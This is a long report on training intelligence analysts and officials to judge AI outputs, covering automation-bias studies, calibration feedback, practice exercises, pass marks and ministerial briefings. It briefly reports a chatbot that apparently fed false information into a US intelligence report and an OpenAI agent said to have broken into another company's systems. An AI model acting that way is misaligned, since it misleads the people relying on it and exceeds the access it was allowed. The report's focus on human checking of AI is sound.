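Several studies have compared people who already know different amounts about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at the aircraft. In most test rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

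Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background from quiz questions, experience with the technology and how much they had heard about it. People with the lowest scores switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts trust it about as much as they should.

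If that is correct, a half-day introduction to AI could leave analysts worse off than no course at all. But the survey is weak evidence. The curve is based on switching rates, which do not separate good switches from bad ones. Very few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers also did not assign people to learn about AI. People who know more about it also differ in their jobs, schooling and interest in technology, and the statistical controls account for only some of these differences.

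A more recent result suggests the opposite about people who know the most about AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which ChatGPT users with more AI literacy overestimated their own performance by more than novices did. Overrating one's performance is not the same as relying too much on AI, so the two findings could both be true. Together they give little support to the idea that general knowledge of AI makes people use it safely. Course designers can reasonably leave open exactly how reliance varies with knowledge and measure it before and after the course, because the results would show if the course had given students just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

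### What the West Point comparison can show

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Cadets learn about military decision-making and working with AI, so the comparison might show the effect of that education.

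In some rounds, participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and in others they read that its testing and training were still under way. Cadets switched their answer 8.5% of the time after advice from the well-tested adviser and 4.6% of the time otherwise. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference in either group.

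A course should produce that sensitivity. In this experiment, though, the researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the adviser described as extensively tested was right no more often than the other. In an agency, the same habit is valuable only if somebody has done the testing and describes it honestly.

In the five easier rounds of Kahn and colleagues' study, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background, attitudes and practice scores. The unadjusted rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they include rounds with right advice in the total.

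According to the paper, cadets and the public rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% and 45.1%. The paper says these rates cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but they may include others. The totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are close to the 524 and 1,560 expected if every easy round with AI advice was counted. If so, many of the "rejections" are rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct answer and there was nothing to change, and the rates would be weak evidence about aversion to algorithms in either group.

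The cadets' better results cannot be credited to West Point's teaching. Cadets choose to apply to the academy, which then selects among them. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were all at one American institution, while the public came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did earned a small amount of course credit.

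The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds, they got 77% right, while the public got 52%, which is little better than guessing. People who know the answer have less reason to change it, and that alone could explain why cadets switched less. Adjusting for practice scores makes this explanation less likely for the wrong-advice result but doesn't rule it out, because each score comes from only five questions and is a rough measure of skill.

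If skill at the task is part of the explanation, subject expertise may protect people as much as AI training does. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped, but even the very experienced readers were then wrong more than half the time. An analyst who joins the Baltic desk from another region may therefore need more training in shipping than in how neural networks work. Experienced analysts on the desk still need practice in catching the tool's mistakes.

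### Feedback on one's own errors

In Dratsch's experiment, the AI's suggestions for the first ten mammograms were correct, to make the system credible, and the errors came later. Opening a course with a string of successful demonstrations builds trust in much the same way, as do an analyst's first weeks with any good tool. Feedback should correct any excess trust, provided people find out when they have accepted an error.

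Kelly and Mandel's review distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives people the right answers and a total score. Performance feedback compares the results they expected with the results they got, for example by telling them that answers they were 90% sure of were right 70% of the time. Several studies found that performance feedback improves calibration, though a few did not. The record for outcome feedback is more mixed, and in one study it made overconfident people underconfident. Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, who get prompt feedback, are very well calibrated. Intelligence analysts get little feedback, and it often comes late.

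The Canadian course gave both kinds of feedback, and the analysts' confidence still only shifted downwards. One reason may be that "you were overconfident" suggests being less confident about everything. Feedback on AI outputs can be more specific. An analyst could learn that they accepted six of the eight mistranslated negatives in an exercise, caught every wrong date, and rejected five translations that were fine. They would then know where to check more closely and where to be less strict. Feedback of this kind is a reasonable design choice, but no experiment described here has tested its effect on reliance.

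Another way to teach calibration is to show people how uncertain an AI is about its predictions. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each. They then judged 100 more, and after each judgment they saw the prediction of an AI that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged cells on their own.

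The researchers showed participants the same AI's predictions in one of three ways. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. A second saw probabilities corrected to match the AI's accuracy, so most were close to 0% or 100%. A third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

The group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated, while the other two groups hardly changed. Its calibration error, a mean squared difference, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, roughly equivalent to a typical gap of 25 percentage points shrinking to 20. The novices had begun by giving far too many answers near 0% and 100%, although they were right only about 70% of the time. An AI whose probabilities were nearly always extreme, and justifiably so, showed them no examples of the more moderate probabilities they should have been giving.

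They learned to be more cautious in general. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts, and the group that saw the cautious probabilities did not learn which cells were hard to judge. This matches the Canadian result, except that everyone here began overconfident, so the added caution helped. Analysts who began underconfident might have got worse. The experiment used a single task, and it tested people in the same session, so the effect may not last.

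Agencies should keep their tools' confidence scores accurate because analysts need them for their work. The paper also warns against secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. In a classroom, an instructor could openly use a display that understates the AI's confidence as an exercise for people who have tested as overconfident. The more important lesson for course design is that a new analyst who works all day with a confident, accurate AI may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

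### Answering first, and reading explanations

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, such as asking analysts to write down an answer before they see the AI's. Others, such as explanations and confidence scores, help people understand how reliable the AI is.

Answering first gives people who have worked through the evidence something to compare the AI's answer with, but none of the experiments in this section tests it against showing people the AI's answer immediately. In a study by Cohen and colleagues, all 27 participants chose an answer to a visual puzzle, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their minds at each step. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Answering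 first did not stop them from rejecting a good deal of useful advice, even though they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past.

It may even have encouraged them to. For every extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, their odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower. Yet their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, averaging 3.66 out of 5 when nearly two-thirds of their answers were wrong.

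Puppart and Aru's study of pupils similarly suggests that telling people to slow down is not enough. Pupils who took longer over advice accepted less of it, whether it was right or wrong. These are correlations, and hard puzzles may have caused both the delay and the rejection. Still, people need more than time to judge whether advice is right. The best reason to have analysts answer before seeing the AI's output in training is that the measures of reliance require an initial answer. In daily work, this is probably worth the time only for outputs that an important judgment depends on.

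Explanations helped people on verbal logic questions but not on visual puzzles. In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% and measured how often people replaced its wrong answers with right ones. On the puzzles, people who read a language model's explanation did this 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. On the logic questions, which came from a law school admission test, people who read explanations corrected wrong answers 47.5% of the time, the highest rate of any group, and accepted 89.2% of the right answers. They also outperformed the AI working alone, which no group did to a meaningful degree on the puzzles.

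A likely reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the question, while a description of a visual pattern mostly just sounds convincing. This remains a guess, because the two experiments used different AI systems and small groups. It suggests teaching analysts to ask whether they can check an explanation. For example, if a model flags a ship as suspicious because it stopped twice near a cable, the analyst can look at the ship's track. An analyst can't check an explanation that is only that the ship's behaviour resembles earlier incidents, and should give it no weight.

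### What a course designer can conclude

The evidence favours a course in which trainees practise on the agency's own tools, with a mix of right and wrong outputs, and get feedback both when they accept a wrong output and when they reject a right one. Lectures on how models work can be short, since none of these experiments found that such knowledge improves reliance by itself. Instructors should warn trainees about the specific conditions in which a particular tool fails. The course is better without general appeals for scepticism or a set of examples that shows only AI disasters.

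This judgement rests on evidence from neighbouring fields. None of these experiments trained all-source analysts to use AI and then measured whether they accepted the right outputs and rejected the wrong ones, so the first agency to run such a course would also be running the first direct test of it. The agency could easily make that test fair. For example, if it can train only half the analysts in March, it can choose them at random, test everyone in April, and train the other half in May.

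## Building the course for analysts

A needs analysis gives the course designer a list of tasks that analysts do badly, with a standard for each and a measure of how far analysts fall short of it. The course should consist mostly of practice at those tasks, and its learning outcomes should be actions an instructor can observe. For example, "knows that language models invent sources" can be rewritten as "opens each cited source and marks whether it supports the sentence that cites it", and "understands base rates" as "works out how many of a tool's flags will be false, given its recall, its false-alarm rate and a rough count of targets".

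### A common core and a module for each role

The course could start with a short core for everyone who handles AI outputs before they reach a decision-maker, then add a module for each role. The times below are estimates.

| Part | Who takes it | What they practise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | All four roles below | Three questions to ask about any tool | Half a day |
| Interpreting | All-source analysts | Accepting, checking and rejecting real outputs | One day |
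| Reviewing | Senior analysts who approve drafts | Finding the judgement in a polished draft that depends on an unchecked output | Half a day |
| Commissioning | Analysts and managers who request model runs | Writing a request that states the question, the material and the errors they can tolerate | Half a day |
| Operating | Data scientists and collection officers | Measuring error rates and writing the note that accompanies each output | One day |

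Reviewers need the core because they have to notice when an analyst has skipped one of its questions. Many people hold two roles and will need two modules.

### Three questions, with an exercise for each

Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* sets out three groups of questions that analysts should be able to answer about any AI tool. These questions make a good core for the course because they will still apply when the agency replaces its tools. The paper does not supply exercises, so the ones below are suggestions with invented figures.

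**Is the tool suited to this question?** Instructors hand out one-page descriptions of three tools and eight questions from past intelligence requirements. Analysts name the tool that could help with each question, or write "none". A ship-tracking classifier can help with "Which vessels slowed down over the cable last week?" but not with "Who ordered them to?" It can't answer "Is the hostile state about to cut the cable?", but it could shorten the list of ships to watch, and analysts who point this out should get credit. At least half the questions should have a suitable tool, or analysts will learn that "none" is the safe answer.

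**Did its developers use comparable data?** Ellison wants analysts to consider the scope, scale, integrity and relevance of the data behind a tool. In this exercise, they read that the classifier learned from four summers of Baltic traffic, mostly trawlers with their transmitters on. They then rank three new batches of material by how often they expect the tool to be wrong, and the instructor reveals the measured error rates:

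- Baltic trawlers in August, many sailing under a new flag: 6%
- Baltic trawlers in January: 8%
- North Sea research vessels in January: 22%

Some analysts will have expected the new flags to cause trouble, and they benefit from finding out that some differences are harmless. The description should also leave out something important, such as who labelled the tracks as suspicious, so that analysts can get credit for asking.

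**What does the output represent?** Ellison distinguishes descriptions, predictive estimates, classifications and causal relationships, because they support different actions. An estimate can help a navy prepare, but only a causal finding indicates what to change. Analysts see that a vessel has scored 0.9 for "suspicious loitering" and decide which of these sentences the score supports:

| Sentence | Supported? |
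|---|---|
| The vessel's track resembles tracks that people labelled suspicious. | Yes |
| A patrol should look at this vessel before those with lower scores. | Yes, if tests show that higher scores find more genuine cases |
| There is a 90% chance that the vessel is preparing sabotage. | No |
| The vessel loitered because of its last port call. | No |
| Closing that port to foreign ships would reduce loitering. | No |

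Ellison also warns that people examine an output less carefully when it matches what they expected. The match may be due to chance, a flaw in the method or deliberate deception. Practice material should therefore include wrong outputs that fit what the analysts already believe.

### One exercise from start to finish

The main exercise in the interpreting module takes about three hours. Instructors run the current tool on data from old cases in which the agency now knows whether the ship stopped over a cable. They then select 24 vessels so that eight of the tool's real outputs are wrong. They do not tell the analysts how many are wrong.

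1. **First judgement.** The analyst spends three minutes on a short file about each vessel, answers yes or no, and gives a confidence level. The software then locks the answer.
2. **AI output.** The analyst sees the tool's answer and its summary of the evidence.
3. **Check by hand.** The analyst has time to compare six of the outputs with the full tracking data. The software picks three at random and the analyst chooses the other three.
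4. **Revision.** The analyst gives a final answer for all 24 vessels, with a one-line reason for each change of mind and each rejection of the tool's answer.
5. **Feedback.** The instructor shows which wrong outputs the analyst accepted, which right ones the analyst rejected, and what each group had in common.

Analysts can direct the checks they choose to where the doubt or potential harm is greatest, while random checks help them estimate how often the tool is wrong. But three random checks are too few for one person to draw conclusions from. Even if a third of the outputs were wrong, all three checks would find no errors about 28% of the time. At work, a team should pool its random checks.

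Suppose one analyst gets these results:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool contradicted the first answer | 6: accepted 4, rejected 2 | 4: accepted 1, rejected 3 |
| Tool agreed with the first answer | 10: accepted 10 | 4: accepted 3, rejected 1 |

The analyst had 14 right answers at first and 18 at the end. The tool had 16, so the two together did better than either alone. The analyst accepted 14 of the tool's 16 right outputs (88%), which meets the 85% standard from the needs analysis, but caught only four of its eight errors (50%), well short of the 80% standard.

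In three of the four errors the analyst missed, the analyst had made the same mistake as the tool. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance exclude such cases, so the instructor has to count them separately. The analyst used all three chosen checks on disagreements and found only one shared mistake, through a random check. The instructor could suggest using one chosen check on an output that matches the analyst's view, particularly if the assessment depends on it. Advising the analyst to be more sceptical of the tool could lower the 88%.

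The analyst then repeats the exercise with new vessels. Instructors should vary the share of wrong outputs between sessions. In the last session, they should match the tool's real error rate and tell the analysts they have done so. Otherwise, analysts who have practised on a tool that is wrong a third of the time may expect the same error rate at work, where the tool is wrong 5% of the time.

### Setting a pass mark

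A single test with 20 errors is too short for a fair pass mark, but three such tests, with 60 errors in total, are long enough. With a pass mark of 42 out of 60, an analyst who catches 80% of errors in the long run will fail only about 2% of the time, and one who catches 60% will pass about 7% of the time. Analysts would also need to reach a separate pass mark for accepting correct outputs, perhaps 45 out of 60.

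The agency can hold one test at the end of the course and the others over the following months. Until analysts pass, a colleague would check any model output that their conclusions depend on. The agency should use the results to decide which work analysts may do alone, but should keep the results out of promotion files, since people who fear for their careers will look for ways around the test.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other imagery for the US government, already applies a similar rule to a different skill. According to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*, the agency trains and qualifies the people who derive exact coordinates from images, because precision-guided weapons may rely on those coordinates. An AI output deserves comparable care when a minister's decision depends on it.

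### When the model changes

Refresher training should be timed to changes in the tool. The team that operates the tool keeps a fixed set of old material with known answers, hides those answers from the supplier, and retests the tool on the set whenever the model or its settings change. If the tool makes the same kinds of errors about as often as before, a short notice to users is enough.

Suppose a new version of a translation and summary tool gets one negative in 40 wrong in a certain dialect, down from one in six. But it leaves a contradictory report out of one summary in ten, up from one in 30. Analysts now need an hour's practice at finding omissions. They also need to hear that they can stop checking every negative, or they will waste time on a fault the new version has mostly fixed.

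This approach matters most where models change often, as they may at the Pentagon, because a monthly refresher for everyone would be expensive and probably ignored. The team should also hold a refresher when its random checks show more errors, since a change in the material can raise error rates even if the model stays the same. US agencies must already train analysts in analytic standards every year, and anyone who has missed a refresher could catch up in that session.

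### What agencies already run

NGA's GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) Responsible AI Training, or GREAT, is the best-documented programme. DefenseScoop reported in June 2024 that the developer version began that April and the user version in May. Lessons follow the stages of building a system, from requirements and data to deployment. In the final exercise, students join a red team, a group that looks for faults, and deal with concerns about a model over three rounds, each with a plot twist. The course was mandatory for staff in the data and digital innovation directorate and optional for everyone else. NGA also asks people who take the certification to sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly, though a scored test would be better evidence of skill than a pledge.

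Breaking Defense (2026) reported that NGA's director aimed to give every employee AI literacy tools and career pathways. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Want to join NGA?* (2026) quoted Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the associate operations director, as saying that new recruits must prove some capability in AI and data management, and that all staff must take training in both. Baker's reported remarks do not cover how long the training lasts or whether it includes GREAT.

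The Pentagon's baseline course will be compulsory, but Graham reported that the department was still creating it in December 2026. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) summarises a separate law that gives the department until 18 December 2026 to add AI-related challenges to its cybersecurity training for military and civilian staff. That training could meet the requirement without teaching anyone how to judge an AI output.

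The CIA has said more about its tools than about how it will teach people to use them. In June 2026, its director promised training but didn't describe a course. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the policy institute's account of a conference it held, doesn't describe one either. An agency looking for a British example should ask the UK Intelligence Assessment Academy what training it has developed since Hughes and colleagues proposed some in 2024.

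| Programme | Audience | Length | Content | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA's GREAT (2024) | Developers and users of AI, in separate versions | Not stated | Stages of development, then a three-round exercise | In one directorate |
| NGA's general training (2026) | All employees | Not stated | AI and data management | Yes |
| Pentagon baseline course (December 2026) | Defence personnel | Still in development | "Very basic" | Yes, once ready |
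| CIA training (promised June 2026) | Officers who use the new tools | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK Intelligence Assessment Academy (2024 proposal) | All-source analysts | Not stated | To follow from a needs analysis | Not stated |

None of these accounts includes an evaluation, such as a comparison of the share of AI errors that analysts caught before and after training. The agencies may have unreleased results. Until they publish some, the existence of these programmes is no evidence that their methods work, and another agency would be unwise to copy a programme without testing it.

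### Who must attend

Voluntary courses, like voluntary tests, can miss the analysts who need them most, but compulsory ones take a lot of staff time. NGA has about 14,500 civilian, military and contract staff, according to Nextgov/FCW, so training each of them for one day would take about 66 years of working time. An agency could reduce this by making the test compulsory for everyone and the lessons compulsory only for those who fail it.

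NGA's 2024 rule required the course only for staff in the directorate that ran AI development, so analysts elsewhere in the agency could use AI outputs without taking it. Anna Rubinstein, then the agency's chief of responsible AI, told DefenseScoop that people who work hands-on with AI, whether they produce its outputs or use them, would get priority for places. Hands-on work with AI is a better basis than directorate for deciding who takes the course.

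Another option is to make training a condition of access. NGA says it will make generative AI widely available to "trained users". This condition is easy to enforce because the system can block untrained users from logging in. But it misses all-source analysts who never log in and receive only a translation or a list of flagged ships from another agency. They may need the training more than the person who ran the tool and saw its settings.

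### Who should teach

General courses taught by outsiders are the quickest to arrange, and AI suppliers offer them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, teaches a course on "AI fluency" that includes a unit on delegation. Students learn to define the work, find out what different AI systems can do, and divide tasks between themselves and the AI. Anthropic also stresses that delegating well takes expertise in one's own field as well as an understanding of AI. This advice is sensible, and some of it would suit the core of an agency's own course.

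A supplier also gains when its customers delegate more work to its product. Its instructors can be honest and still choose examples in which the product does well. They usually can't see classified material, so they don't know how often the product fails on it.

Teaching in-house does not remove conflicts of interest. Ellison's warning about them also covers specialist colleagues, since a team that has spent two years building a classifier wants people to use it. The safest arrangement is for the supplier or development team to explain how the tool works and disclose its known failures, while staff who neither sell nor build the tool choose the practice cases, keep the answers and mark the results.

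The same division should apply if the teacher is an AI. Baker told the Defense One Tech Summit that he uses an AI agent at work and hopes it will help to train him. An agent could tutor analysts for as long as they need and write plenty of practice questions. But if it runs on the same model as the tool that analysts are learning to check, it may miss that tool's errors, so people should set and mark the test.

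### Keeping the skills that checking requires

Checking an AI summary by hand requires someone who can write a good one. If AI does all the routine work, new analysts may never learn how, and experienced ones may get worse. DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026) reports that Sasha Muth, NGA's deputy director of human development, fears the agency will lose a lot of expertise within five years because it has automated the tasks that taught people their trade. Her remark mainly concerned personnel work and was not based on data, but it applies at least as well to analysts, who learn what a normal week of shipping looks like by reading many routine reports.

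The CIA expects to benefit from the same change. According to SCSP, the agency plans for AI to take over routine sifting so that officers can concentrate on critical thinking, mentoring and important judgements. This could work well for analysts who developed their judgement by sifting, but it is less clear how new analysts will develop theirs unless the agency uses the time it saves for mentoring.

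Writers in the CIA's journal emphasise different dangers. Edmondson, in *Judgment Under Tempo*, argues that digital platforms which reward speed can gradually make deep understanding harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that the US intelligence agencies could become obsolete if they do not change. Both could be right, so an agency needs a rule for choosing which work to hand over to AI.

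Martin's account of intelligence as delegation is a useful starting point, though it concerns decision-makers and intelligence services rather than analysts and models. In it, decision-makers delegate what they cannot access or lack the capacity to process. By that reasoning, an analyst has a strong case for having a model search 10,000 intercepts, since nobody could read them all. The case for having a model weigh three conflicting reports is much weaker, because the analyst has time to do it and a decision-maker is relying on the analyst's judgement.

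Jay Harless, NGA's director of human development, told the same panel as Muth that the agency similarly separates work into tasks to automate, tasks to support with AI and tasks to keep "purely human". Final assessments and decisions belong in the last group. But an analyst who makes only the final assessment, from material that AI has selected and summarised, may slowly lose the ability to tell when the selection is poor. People therefore need to keep doing some routine tasks for practice, even where AI does them well.

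New analysts could spend their first few months writing summaries themselves and comparing them with the tool's. Experienced analysts could keep writing a small random share of summaries by hand, perhaps one in 20. The handmade sample that Ellison recommends for checking a tool would also keep the analysts in practice.

The main exercise can also show whether analysts' skills are declining, because they record an answer before they see the AI's. Forty analysts judging 24 vessels each produce 960 unaided answers. If 70% of those answers are right one year and 60% the next, on cases of equal difficulty and with much the same staff, the difference is too large to be due to chance. The analysts' final answers might not show the decline at all, because a better tool could raise the final score even as their own judgment got worse.

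## Preparing senior decision-makers and their staff

Senior decision-makers can misread an assessment, or ask a chatbot instead, even if analysts have learned to check AI outputs well. They have far less time for training than analysts, and they need it for a different job. They seldom see raw AI outputs, but they have to judge whether an assessment that relies on them is good enough to act on, and what action it justifies.

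### What officials and officers make of AI

The 16 senior British officials in the CETaS exercise scrutinised the AI material unusually closely, and a minority asked how the system had been used before, evaluated and trained. Hughes and colleagues report that the officials trusted AI more to spot events than to explain causes, so they would let an AI finding start an investigation but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

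That rule makes sense for an unfamiliar classifier, but not for every tool. A translation system with a long record of accuracy may deserve more trust than a new human source. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to demand less assurance as AI becomes part of daily life. Familiarity would be a bad reason to do so, because a minister's experience with a chatbot at home is not evidence of how well a ship classifier works.

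American officers' trust in a system also depends on what they read about it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of a military AI system and rated their trust in each system described. The descriptions varied in purpose, accuracy, human control, casualties, regulation and other features. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least. It was 0.68 when people and the system shared control, and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. Both American and international regulation also raised trust.

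The study is about strategic decisions, but its scenarios describe technology used in a large war, not intelligence reports. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, for systems that caused the most civilian deaths, so some officers may have been rating whether they approved of the result rather than whether the system would work. The findings on accuracy and regulation are still a useful warning. If a supplier's claim of 95% accuracy or an official approval raises officials' trust, they need to know what the tests covered.

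Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 American practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. When asked what the national security community understands least about AI, some cited senior officials' lack of technical expertise, which they thought left the government dependent on industry's claims. Others thought the community overestimated AI in some areas and underestimated it in others.

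*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) surveyed people recruited through professional networks and referrals, 93% of whom had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Such people are likely to notice when a superior knows little about AI, and the survey did not test anyone's knowledge. Mauro also notes that the survey closed in July 2026, shortly before an OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems, so opinions may have shifted since.

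None of these studies establishes whether senior officials rely on AI too much or too little. An instructor who assumes either may lead some participants to rely on it less appropriately than before.

### Officials' confidence in their own judgement

The evidence on how officials handle uncertainty in general is much better. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, who were attending courses at four defence colleges. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

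Statements that officials thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280 (lower is better). Answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse. They had some sense of which statements were more likely than others, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

Friedman then tried a remedy that took two minutes on average. A random group of officials began the survey by reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. The group scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read the message.

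That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the officials still did worse than if they had answered "50%" to every question. Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement, so the officials mostly became less sure of everything, as the Canadian analysts did after their calibration course. Friedman tested them immediately afterwards, on quick survey questions that did not involve AI output, so the effect may not last or extend to real decisions.

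Friedman advises officials to lower their confidence in other people's advice as well as in their own judgments. This could be a mistake with formal intelligence assessments, because Canadian analysts' real forecasts were already underconfident, and a minister who discounted them further would make them less accurate. Training should teach officials to apply this correction to their own first impressions.

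Officials also tended to accept whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions in this part of the study, they came to 110%. An AI tool that searches for hostile accounts also presents one claim at a time, so officials should routinely ask for the innocent explanation.

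### Whether decision-makers need training at all

One government official told Hughes and colleagues that a report has gone wrong if it "requires any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". This view has considerable merit, because ministers are short of time and it is the analysts' job to allow for an AI tool's limitations. A minister who only partly understands an error rate may also make worse decisions than one who accepts the analysts' confidence rating.

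Hughes and colleagues disagree, citing the pandemic to conclude that leaders need some technical training before they can base major decisions on statistical information. According to Barker's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the inquiry heard that many ministers doubted their ability to understand technical material. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had particular trouble with statistics. The second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has a chapter on scientific and technical advice.

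The pandemic is weaker evidence for training than it seems. Leaders had difficulty with the science, but nobody trained some ministers and compared them with the rest. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the inquiry that Johnson's difficulty was not necessarily unique. ITV's *'Bamboozled': Boris Johnson was 'confused' by science, Covid inquiry hears* (2023) also quotes him as saying that he would not have tried to get too many scientific concepts across in meetings with Johnson. Limiting the concepts simplifies the message, which is what opponents of training recommend. The inquiry heard on the same day that Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, had introduced one policy without consulting scientists, a problem that a course in statistics would not have fixed.

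But clear writing has limits too. Analysts can explain in plain English that the classifier flags 5,850 social media accounts, of which 900 belong to a hostile state, but they can't decide whether stopping the 900 during an election is worth suspending 4,950 innocent voters' accounts. That is a political choice, and a minister who takes "flagged" to mean "hostile" will make it without realising. Ministers also ask questions in meetings, where whoever is in the room has to answer without the careful editing that a report gets.

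The official was right that a report should not require technical skill, but wrong about its readers, who still need to know what to ask and what an AI output can justify. An hour is a reasonable amount of time to spend on that, though nobody has tested whether it is enough.

### A session of about an hour

Before the session, officials could complete Friedman's survey online and receive their own results in private. Running the survey and producing individual feedback for a whole class took about 20 minutes, and Friedman has published the code.

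| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Read a half-page assessment, then write down a decision and one question |
| 10–25 | Learn five questions, and practise telling useful answers from evasive ones |
| 25–45 | Decide two cases that look alike but deserve different decisions |
| 45–55 | Put opposite questions to a chatbot and compare the answers |
| 55–60 | Find out whom to call about an AI-enriched assessment, and how quickly they will answer |

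The five questions should fit on a card. Officials also need examples of answers, because a confident reply can end the discussion without answering the question. The examples here are invented and concern the social media accounts.

| Question | Useful answer | Answer to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Would the main judgement stand without the AI? | "Yes. Two agents reported the campaign before we ran the tool." | "AI was only one of our inputs." |
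| How often is the tool right on material like this? | "We investigated 200 of this month's flagged accounts, and 30 were hostile." | "It's 95% accurate." |
| What evidence did not come from an AI tool? | "Payment records link 40 of the accounts to one contractor." | "A second model agrees." |
| What is the best innocent explanation? | "They could be real supporters who copy each other's posts." | "There isn't one." |
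| What does this justify doing? | "Asking the platforms to investigate, but not accusing a state." | "The tool is very confident." |

An answer can be useful even if it is bad news, such as 30 out of 200. If there is time for only one question, it should be the first, because the others matter much less if the judgement would stand anyway.

The two cases give officials practice in acting on the answers. In both, a classifier has flagged accounts that spread a false polling date, and officials must decide whether to ask the platforms to suspend the accounts immediately. In the first case, it has flagged 1,000 accounts. Investigators have checked a random 200 and found 180 hostile, and payment records support the finding. In the second, it has flagged 5,850 accounts, only 30 of a random 200 were hostile, and there is no other evidence. Suspension is much easier to defend in the first case.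 An official who refuses it in both has learned to distrust the classifier regardless of the evidence, which is no better than approving suspension in both.

The session should leave out how neural networks learn, the names of explanation methods and advice on writing prompts. One person interviewed by Hughes and colleagues warned that too much detail about a tool could lead decision-makers to give the tool more weight than other sources.

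It should also leave out dramatic failures. *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) describes a chatbot that reportedly fed false information into a US intelligence report. Officials would remember that story for years, and it might lead them to distrust a sound translation tool that has nothing in common with the chatbot. Rejecting one system because another failed publicly is the kind of mistake that Hughes and colleagues list among the biases AI can make worse.

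### Why private offices and advisers should attend

A minister's private office decides what the minister reads and often shortens it. Training its staff may be more useful than training the minister. They see more assessments than the minister, and they can ask analysts the five questions the day before a meeting. If the questions first come up in the meeting, the minister may have to decide before anyone can find the answers.

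Hill uses the term "formation–authorisation gap" for the difference between the grounds a decision needs and the grounds that reach the person who authorises it. A short summary can avoid this gap by keeping every condition that matters, including conditions that a long report might bury. Private secretaries can practise by cutting a two-page assessment to half a page, then asking a colleague who has seen only the short version to answer the five questions. If the colleague can't tell that the main judgement depends on an AI tool, the secretary has cut too much.

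Political advisers should attend because they give ministers arguments from outside the intelligence system, and some of those arguments may now come from chatbots. If possible, they should attend the same session as the minister, so that each knows what questions the other has learned to ask.

### A longer tabletop exercise

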